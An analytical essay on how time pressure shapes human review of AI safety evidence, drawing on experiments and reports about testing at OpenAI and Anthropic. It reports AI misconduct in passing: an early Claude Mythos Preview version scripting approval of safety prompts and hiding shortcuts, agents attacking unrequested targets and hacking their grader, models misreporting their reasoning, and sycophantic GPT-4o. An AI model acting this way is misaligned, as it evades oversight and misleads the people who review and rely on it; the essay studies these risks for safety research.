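When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44 per cent of its starting level if they had seen the photographs for 2 seconds, and by 31 per cent if they had seen them for 10 seconds. This suggests that rushing made people accept more of the system's errors, but the difference could be due to chance because the system made only two errors at each time limit. People also couldn't look at the photographs again, so they had no way to check the system's answer.

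### Pathologists and radiologists

The most relevant experiment with professionals is by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. It asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone at first, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimates to help them, and had limited time for half the images on each occasion. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers measured reliance as:

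reliance = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|final estimate − AI's estimate| + |final estimate − first estimate|)

A reliance score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. If an expert correctly estimates 20 per cent, then sees an AI estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30, the score is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The revised estimate is also above 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, so the expert would wrongly judge the sample fit for testing.

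Average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the effect of time pressure. But in about 7 per cent of the aided estimates, wrong advice led an expert from the correct side of the 25 per cent line to the wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Seven per cent of 560 estimates is about 39 cases, so a modest change in frequency would be hard to detect.

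The reliance measure does not account for direction, so hurried experts whose estimates varied more would appear to rely more on the AI. In a separate analysis that did account for direction, the AI's estimate also had more influence under time pressure. In an earlier paper by the same team, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), experts relied more on the AI when hurried, but their average confidence hardly changed (3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.65). A manager therefore might not be able to tell from reviewers' confidence that they had begun to rely more on the AI.

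Experience reduces over-reliance but may not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish its credibility, its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment did not vary time pressure, so people can evidently over-rely on AI without a tight deadline.

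In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, doctors with at least 11 years' experience were the only group that the AI did not tend to mislead. They were also less likely than medical students to stick with their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

### Whether people use the time AI saves

AI could improve a hurried review by freeing time for the hardest part. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours and need 30 of them to read test reports. If accurate AI summaries cut the reading to 5 hours, they have 35 hours left to investigate strange results instead of 10. An unaided team would need a 65-hour deadline to have that much time.

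Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they were city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a dispute over polluted water. They had seven documents, some of them unreliable, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on which documents to trust. Some participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model.

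| When people could use AI | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had AI from the start tended to do better than people without it when they had 10 minutes, but worse when they had 30. The experiment as a whole supports this reversal well, although no single comparison with the group without AI was statistically significant. Unlike in the alien puzzles, hurried people with AI did much worse than unhurried people without it.

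An extra 20 minutes raised the scores of people without AI by three points, but raised the scores of people who had AI from the start by only about one point or less. In that extra time, people who had AI from the start added almost no arguments that the chatbot had not already given them. With 30 minutes, people who had AI throughout were also worse than people without AI at judging which documents to trust (34 per cent correct, compared with 44 per cent).

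False claims by the chatbot probably don't explain these results, since the researchers had tested it and found no misrepresented documents. People seem to have stopped thinking once they had a reasonable answer, which is called premature closure. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) reports something similar among 348 people making business decisions. Those who used AI considered more factors but in less depth, felt more overloaded, and were no better at predicting what would happen.

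With 30 minutes, people who wrote first and consulted the chatbot afterwards scored as well as people without AI, and their arguments were less one-sided. With 10 minutes, they had the lowest scores of all. A company that wants reviewers to form their own view before consulting AI therefore has to give them time to do both.

### When it pays to follow the AI

A simple formula shows when checking AI advice is better than accepting all of it:

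accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If *a* is the chance that the AI is right, someone who accepts all its advice has an accuracy of *a*. People who check the advice wrongly reject a share *f* of the AI's right answers and correct a share *c* of its wrong ones. Checking improves accuracy only when it corrects more errors than it introduces, which means (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *af*.

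Suppose people correct half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, they do better than they would by accepting all its answers, as long as they reject fewer than 21 per cent of its right ones. If it is right 92 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 4 per cent. Hurried people are therefore often sensible to rely on an accurate AI.

This changes if some mistakes matter far more than others. An AI that summarises 99 of 100 test results correctly has excellent average accuracy, but the company could still approve a dangerous model if the one incorrect summary was of the result that showed the danger.

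How many of an AI's mistakes people correct depends partly on how easy the mistakes are to see. Explanations of the AI's advice don't necessarily help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations changed how often people followed the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate. People were best at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones when they saw no explanation. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time limits and financial incentives could improve or worsen people's use of AI advice, depending on the kind of explanation.

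Even easily spotted mistakes in AI advice do harm if people don't check for them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, whose answers take only seconds to check. In the first of three experiments, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when the chatbot was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. In the second experiment, correct chatbot answers offset some of the harm from time pressure, while wrong ones lowered accuracy whether or not people were rushed.

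Reviewers who don't have time to check every claim could check a random sample. If 5 per cent of an AI's claims are wrong, 60 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong claim. If only one claim in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 6 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal an AI that is often wrong, but it is a poor way to find a single false claim that a person or an AI has placed where it matters most.

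### Advice from the system under review

None of these experiments asked people to judge whether the AI advising them could be trusted. The AI's errors were accidental or built in by the researchers, and the AI had nothing to gain from them. In a safety review, the adviser might be the model under review or a closely related one. A misaligned model might give bad advice about itself even if its advice on everything else was good.

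A good record on routine work is weak evidence that a model is trustworthy if a misaligned model would do that work equally well. Suppose both kinds of model summarise routine tests correctly 95 per cent of the time. A reviewer who sees ten correct summaries should be exactly as unsure as before about which kind of model wrote them. Yet the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed many wrong suggestions after only ten good ones.

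These experiments also mostly gave people a wrong answer that they could reject. A misleading summary might instead leave out an alarming result, so reviewers would have no wrong answer to reject. To find the omission, they would have to go back to the original records, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A model from another developer could write a second summary for comparison, though models trained in similar ways may omit the same things.

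The tasks were also short, lasting from seconds to half an hour. *Offloading Score* (2026) compared people who had one hour for a coding task with people who had four hours. But it assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used this assumption to validate a new measure, so it is not an independent test of whether time pressure has that effect.

AI advice may also make people less willing to leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when people had an incentive to be accurate. The AI's advice in that research was almost always wrong, so the effect of a mostly reliable adviser is unknown. Reviewers could keep their doubts in view by writing down what they don't know before they read the AI's conclusion.

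## How much time AI companies have given safety judgments

People tend to rely more on AI advice when they are hurried, so it matters how much time reviewers at AI companies have had. The companies have published few exact figures. Most of what outsiders know comes from company documents, statements by outside testers and anonymous accounts from employees, which are not equally reliable. These sources describe some very short reviews, one admitted mistake and a few occasions when a company chose to wait.

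### From months to days at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from several months to a few days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), the reason for the cut was competition, and the newspaper's sources were eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Some testers had less than a week for a new model, o3, while GPT-4's testers had six months in 2023 and found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said OpenAI should be growing more cautious, not less.

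These accounts are anonymous, but METR, which tests models for OpenAI, has said similar things on the record. METR reports that for its February 2025 evaluation of GPT-4.5, it received an earlier version of the model a week before release. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting the model act as an agent. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Short tests tend to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. METR added that testing before release could not manage the risks alone, which would be true even with more time.

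OpenAI disputed that it had become careless. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient (The Decoder). A former technical employee said it was bad practice for OpenAI to test "checkpoints", which are versions of a model still in development, but OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the models it released. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

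OpenAI is right that the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how much testing gets done, since software can run tests in an afternoon that once took people weeks. But automated tests check only what somebody has thought to measure.

### An update that felt "slightly off"

Two weeks later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had missed the problem, which none of its tests measured.

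OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who had talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had no test for it in its release process. It decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

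The testers sensed that something was wrong before they could say what, which Kahneman and Klein count as real expertise. But this is a single case, and people know about it because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI has not said how often its testers have had doubts about updates that then caused no trouble. If they have doubts about most updates, a company that held back every update they doubted would release very little.

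It is also uncertain whether lack of time contributed. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* treats OpenAI's admissions as signs that the release was premature, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline. More days of the same tests would probably have produced the same good results. A pause would have helped if someone had used it to ask the testers what felt wrong and write a test for it. OpenAI describes only two options, launching the update or withholding it.

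The episode also weakens OpenAI's argument about checkpoints. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but the company thinks that together they may have caused the problem. A version nearly identical to the final model could therefore still behave differently in an important way.

OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. A chatbot update is easy to reverse, but the damage would be much harder to undo if a company had relied on a misaligned model for months of alignment research.

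Outside testers got better information later that year. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints for work on risks such as deception and evading oversight (OpenAI). OpenAI also answered METR's questions about whether the test results might be misleading, and METR (2025) reports that the answers increased its confidence in the results. Good information may help testers more than a few extra weeks would, but they still depend on the company to answer honestly.

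### A model that helped to test itself

Anthropic has described its own time pressure in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It warned that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure it, and that staff might accept code changes they didn't fully understand if schedules stayed tight.

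Anthropic thought the risk was low for this model because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence for it may have come from software the model had helped to fix. External testers and studies of the model's internal workings provided other evidence, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on the model's honesty. People outside the company know about this problem only because Anthropic admitted it.

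Anthropic was also relying more on people's impressions, for example to judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace a junior researcher working remotely. The model's scores on standard tests were roughly high enough that the tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic based its answer mainly on staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher with the tools they had or expected soon, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tools. A separate internal team reviewed the assessment before the chief executive and another senior official decided. Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, but published it only after the launch.

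### Twenty-four hours before internal use

Companies also have to decide when their own staff can use a new model. This decision is closer to the one they expect to face in crunch time, because a model can do alignment research without going on sale.

Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. In February 2026, it was worried enough about the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview to add a 24-hour review before staff could use it. According to the model's system card, specialists in alignment, security and the internal workings of models ran about a dozen checks at once. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and research leaders agreed.

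The review missed the most concerning behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. These versions took reckless shortcuts and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. In one case that monitoring detected, an early version couldn't start a second AI agent with the safety prompts switched off, so it started one with the prompts on and wrote a script that pressed the key to approve them.

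Anthropic concluded that the 24-hour limit had encouraged reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures. Other failures were hard to find because they were rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, reviewers who checked a random sample of 1,000 responses would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing an attempt. They would need to check about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

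More time would have solved only part of the problem, because the automated tests could not easily imitate very long working sessions, where much of the trouble occurred, and a small group of testers could not use the model in as many ways as the whole company would. Anthropic has said it will repeat the review for future models and practise it beforehand on earlier versions.

Anthropic also believes that the review's main finding was correct, because the model seemed to be trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The 24-hour review was added to the old procedure, and a much longer assessment followed. In April Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, because people could have used its hacking skills to attack other systems. It offered the model only to a few partners for defensive work. The company's safety policy did not require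 this, so commercial pressure does not always determine what a company does.

### The companies call for a slower pace

By September 2026 the heads of several companies were saying publicly that they needed more time. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

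Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it well. This is consistent with the speed-accuracy model, in which more time helps only when there is informative evidence to collect.

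Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

These statements did not give reviewers any more time, and the leaders had reasons besides safety to make them. Congress was considering restrictions on AI shortly before an election, and Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid rules it disliked. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their calls would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

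### What employees told Axios

Ten weeks later, the news site Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that internal tests had found the models difficult or impossible to control, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

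Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety, which is a prediction rather than a report of something that had happened. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they may not be typical of the companies' staff, since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. Some of the concern is on the record, though, as in September, when Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

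An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly, and that it had delayed training a recent model.

### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Amodei gave details of that delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks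 after selling shares to the public, when it had new investors to satisfy.

The account of the delay comes from Anthropic itself. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway, but offers no evidence. Another reader replies that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public.

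Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up half its lead. But the delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
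|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

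The first figure is presumably so small because research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods and make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks it is a slight underestimate, and all these forecasts are very uncertain. Amodei was describing how far the delay might set Anthropic back in its race with competitors, so the forecasts don't contradict him. Neither figure measures how much the safety staff could achieve in six weeks.

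Anthropic has decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. The estimates assume that a company keeps up the wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, which Anthropic hasn't promised to do.

Two weeks is 14 times as long as the review of Mythos Preview, and reviewers would have the finished model to examine. But as Lotz describes it, the wait applies only to capabilities research, so Anthropic could still have a new model do alignment research on the first day.

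## Which effects would reach people judging alignment evidence

Someone has to approve a new model before it does alignment research, probably by a set date. Staff may also have to respond within hours when a model does something alarming, and a company's leaders may spend months deciding whether to slow down while rivals advance. These situations differ in how long they last, who is involved and what they have to do, so different effects of pressure would matter in each. Nobody has tested these effects on people judging alignment evidence, so applying them to AI companies is an inference.

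### Approving a model by a set date

Suppose a company gives eight reviewers ten working days to decide whether to let a model do alignment research. Acute stress lasts a few hours at most, so it would matter mainly at a tense meeting, while lack of time would affect every day of the review. Patent examiners search less and grant more patents when they have less time, which suggests that hurried reviewers would read less and miss reasons to refuse.

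Some evidence takes longer to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Some resembles ordinary science, in which people can test a claim with another experiment. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing, and he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of checking research this way. A safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough for some use, is partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of results into one assessment of the risk.

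Reviewers can read a score in seconds, but working out whether a dozen good scores support the conclusion may take days. So hurried reviewers would probably check the numbers and neglect the argument.

William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, ranks the evidence a company might have about a dangerous system. He worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning. From best to worst, his list is roughly:

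1. A mathematical proof that harm is impossible, which he thinks nobody can produce for AI.
2. A theory good enough to estimate the risk precisely.
3. A safety case that scientists broadly accept, combined with tests.
4. Extensive tests that try to reveal dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Dangerous behaviour that developers have understood and fixed, along with all similar problems.
6. Dangerous behaviour that developers have only patched.
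7. An argument in which independent reviewers have found serious holes.
8. An argument that no independent reviewer has seen.
9. "Vibes", or impressions from limited use.

A deadline could push a review down this list even if no one chose to lower the standard. Developers might patch a fault because they have no time to understand it, or outside reviewers might not finish before the launch. Saunders considers a patch unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic, because developers who don't understand one problem can't know how many similar ones remain. He ranks impressions last as evidence that a system is safe. An impression that something is wrong can still be a good reason to investigate, as it was when OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o.

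A judge may also accept a bad argument because nobody finds its flaw in time. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI. Two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. The dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither debater could locate the mistake. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would demand that they identify it.

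AI systems could produce arguments like this without meaning to deceive anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could yield convincing but "catastrophically misleading" safety assessments even if the AI agents weren't trying to sabotage it. Reviewers working to a deadline would be less likely to find the flaw.

As a protection, Saunders suggests requiring benefits far larger than the estimated harm. He thinks benefits ten times the harm might justify a risk if people are confident they aren't making tenfold errors, but benefits 1.1 times the harm would not. If reviewers underestimate the expected harm threefold, an apparent ratio of 10 is really about 3.3, so approval is still worthwhile. An apparent ratio of 1.1 is really about 0.4, so approval does more harm than good. Nobody knows how much a two-week deadline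 adds to such errors, but a wide margin helps whatever their cause.

### The first hours after an incident

Acute stress is most likely to matter just after a serious incident. Staff might learn that a model has attacked another company and not know how to stop it, while executives watch them try. In laboratories, cortisol rises most when people face a task they can't control while others judge them. This suggests that staff would fixate on the most striking clue, struggle to keep several explanations in mind and fall back on familiar responses.

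Acting quickly may still be right. In the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, the AI carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At a steady pace, that is about 290 an hour, so half an hour of discussion would have allowed nearly 150 more. Staff who have practised stopping a model should probably stop it first and look for the cause afterwards, provided they can safely restart it.

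Stress seems more likely to harm the separate task of finding the cause. Stressed staff might blame an outside hacker or an ordinary bug because they have dealt with those before. But stress doesn't explain the slowest part of OpenAI's response. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and the company's realisation that its own models were responsible. Staff presumably didn't know they had an emergency for much of that time, so better monitoring would have helped them more than being calmer.

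Stressed staff could also overreact. They might misread a log and shut down a system that was doing useful alignment research, or abandon a training method that had nothing to do with the incident. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the Cuban missile crisis, believed the group would probably have taken much riskier action if it had had 24 hours to decide instead of 13 days. This is only a guess, but it illustrates how haste can lead to drastic action as well as complacency.

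Threat or stress helped people recognise danger in some experiments and slowed them down in others, so we can't tell from the experiments which error is more likely. A company could limit the damage from either error by letting the staff on duty stop a model for a day and having a rested team decide what happens next.

### Months of choosing while rivals advance

Over several months, leaders would have many calm days to reconsider anything they decided under stress. Group effects fit this situation better than the effects of acute stress, because the same few people would meet repeatedly, know what the chief executive wanted and each hold facts that the others lacked. They would probably drift towards the chief executive's preference, which could be to slow down or to continue.

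Loss framing also fits, because a rival's progress can make slowing down look like a loss. Suppose a company can delay its next model by six weeks, or continue and accept a one-in-four chance of an incident that sets it back 24 weeks. Both options cost six weeks on average. With the formula for subjective value and an *r* of 0.5, the choice depends on what leaders compare the options with:

| Starting point | Slow down | Continue | Preferred option |
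|---|---|---|---|
| The company's current position | Lose 6 weeks: −√6 = −2.4 | 25% chance of losing 24 weeks: −0.25 × √24 = −1.2 | Continue |
| Its position after an incident | Gain 18 weeks: √18 = 4.2 | 75% chance of gaining 24 weeks: 0.75 × √24 = 3.7 | Slow down |

Leaders would continue if they saw their present lead as something they could lose, but slow down if they pictured the incident first. Experiments that vary the wording of a choice support this kind of reversal, but most use imaginary problems that people answer in minutes. It is unknown whether the effect would last through months of argument, and stress doesn't reliably strengthen it.

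Some of Saunders's principles would make the decision depend less on how leaders see it at the time. He wants companies in a race to write down in advance when they would stop, for example if they had a large lead. He also wants them to check how close their rivals really are, so that they don't "race [their] own shadow". A company that stopped could stay open and work on making models of fixed capability more reliable. He thinks companies should try negotiation even if it seems unlikely to succeed, because it has little downside compared with racing.

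In an interview that Reed dates to 29 June 2026, Irving said that AI development should slow down now, and ideally would have done so already. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, might be enough. He thinks it is hard for one company to slow down alone, but that doing so could bring the others closer to agreement. He says chief executives are willing to discuss only joint action, and calls this a "very convenient argument".

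Amodei argues for staying ahead because a leading company has more power to get others to adopt its safety practices. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Someone could sincerely make both arguments without being under stress.

### How close the evidence comes, and which way people would err

The entries in the last column are inferences:

| Effect | Strength of evidence | Closeness to the situation | Likely error |
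|---|---|---|---|
| **Dated sign-off** | | | |
| Reading less and stopping early | Strong | Fairly close: patent examiners | Accepting a weak safety case |
| Approving when time runs out | Moderate; disputed for legal drug deadlines | Fairly close: patents and drugs | Accepting a weak safety case |
| Relying more on AI advice | Moderate | Partly close: some professionals, but short tasks | Repeating the AI's mistakes |
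| **First hours after an incident** | | | |
| Skipping options and holding less in mind | Moderate; small average effects | Distant: mostly students | Either |
| Taking in bad news better | Limited | Partly close: includes firefighters on duty | Possibly a false alarm |
| **Months-long choice** | | | |
| Following a directive leader | Fairly consistent | Partly close: small groups and historical cases | Towards the leader's preference |
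| Leaving out facts only one person knows | Moderate | Distant: students choosing imaginary drugs | Towards what most already believe |
| Seeing slower progress as a loss | Strong for wording, weak for stress | Distant: imaginary problems and small bets | Continuing |
| Growing cautious after days of raised cortisol | Weak | Distant: 36 volunteers taking tablets | Slowing unnecessarily |

Which error matters more depends on the stakes. Suppose a company reviews 100 models, of which 10 are untrustworthy. The figures below are invented, and count each wrong refusal as one unit of harm:

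| Reviewers | Bad models approved | Good models refused | Harm if a bad approval costs 99 units | Harm if it costs 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 9 | 207 | 19 |
| Hurried and inclined to approve | 4 | 3 | 399 | 23 |
| Frightened and inclined to refuse | 1 | 27 | 126 | 32 |

The frightened reviewers do best when a bad approval is catastrophic, even though they wrongly refuse 27 models, but they do worst when a bad approval is only five times as bad as a wrong refusal. A false alarm can also reduce safety, because the refused model might have done alignment research that the company needed. Staff who have seen 27 false alarms may also pay less attention to the next alarm.

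### Would calm people make the same choices?

The main rival explanation is that pressure has little effect. Companies might accept weak evidence because their staff profit from releasing models, because they already believed the models would be safe, or because people who believe this are more likely to join and stay. If so, the same staff would make the same choices when calm and with unlimited time.

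Saunders describes a discussion that fits this explanation. OpenAI's draft safety policy defined a "Critical" level of risk but didn't rule out releasing a system at that level. A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. OpenAI was debating a policy for future systems, so an emergency doesn't explain the question. But incentives evidently didn't decide everything, because Saunders also reports that he and others argued for a commitment not to release such systems unless the company could reduce the risk, and that OpenAI adopted one.

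He thinks a decision this risky should involve people who have no conflict of interest. He doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. He also says under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff risked losing equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, though OpenAI later took steps to undo those agreements. An employee could stay silent for that reason without feeling hurried or stressed.

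Beliefs can also predate the pressure. Irving says that he and Amodei disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained to behave well would keep doing so as it became more capable. Amodei expected it would. Irving has since become more doubtful, partly because of a DeepMind project in which a model learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions but still wrote racist poetry. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei still asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

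But Amodei's beliefs about the need to slow down, at least, have changed. After the Hugging Face incident, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet.

Selection could shift a company's judgment even if nobody changed their mind. Irving suggests there may be an "evaporative cooling" effect in how much people trust good behaviour to carry over to stronger models. If doubters leave, those who remain will be more trusting on average. Suppose half of a company's 100 safety staff are worried, and each year 30 per cent of the worried and 10 per cent of the others leave without being replaced. After three years about 17 worried people and 36 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 50 to 32 per cent. Saunders says that many or all of those who spoke against releasing Critical systems have left OpenAI.

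Selection can also work the other way. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, which would bring in people who worry more. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the six-week delay says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, a sacrifice that commercial incentives alone wouldn't explain.

An experiment could separate these explanations from the effects of pressure. Researchers could give company staff and independent reviewers the same evidence about models with planted flaws, and randomly allow each person two days or two weeks. The two explanations predict different shares of flawed models approved, for example:

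| Cause of wrong approvals | Staff, 2 days | Staff, 2 weeks | Independents, 2 days | Independents, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Incentives, beliefs or selection | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

To isolate stress, researchers would have to give all reviewers the same amount of time and make only some of them defend their verdicts in front of a hostile panel. If those reviewers showed a stronger stress response and approved flawed models more often, stress would be the more likely cause.

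An exercise would weaken the incentives, because nobody profits from approving a practice model, so real reviews could be a useful check. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders given access similar to an employee's. They could record their verdicts before hearing the staff's, and companies could compare reviews whose deadlines moved for unrelated reasons, such as a late delivery of chips. If staff were more lenient than the evaluators at every deadline, incentives or beliefs would be the likelier cause. Time pressure would be the likelier cause if both groups became more lenient as time ran short. Evaluators are also a selected group, and may be unusually worried about AI.

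Until someone collects such evidence, incentives and prior beliefs seem to explain choices that last months better than time pressure does. The case for an independent effect of time pressure is stronger for sign-offs with a deadline, because of the patent evidence. But the explanations overlap, since commercial incentives are often the reason for the deadline.

### Will AI help ease the pressure?

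Carlsmith expects automated alignment research to relieve some of the time pressure. If only people can do this research, companies may have to hold back AI progress for a long time while people finish it, but AI systems could work fast enough to keep up. In *AI for AI safety*, he argues more broadly for using the most advanced AI to improve safety. He would begin with research that people can check by experiment, and use the results to develop better ways of checking conceptual work.

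Cotra is also fairly optimistic, and compares the companies' plan to police using cars to catch criminals who have cars. But Wiblin points out that no company has said what fraction of its AI labour it would move to safety work.

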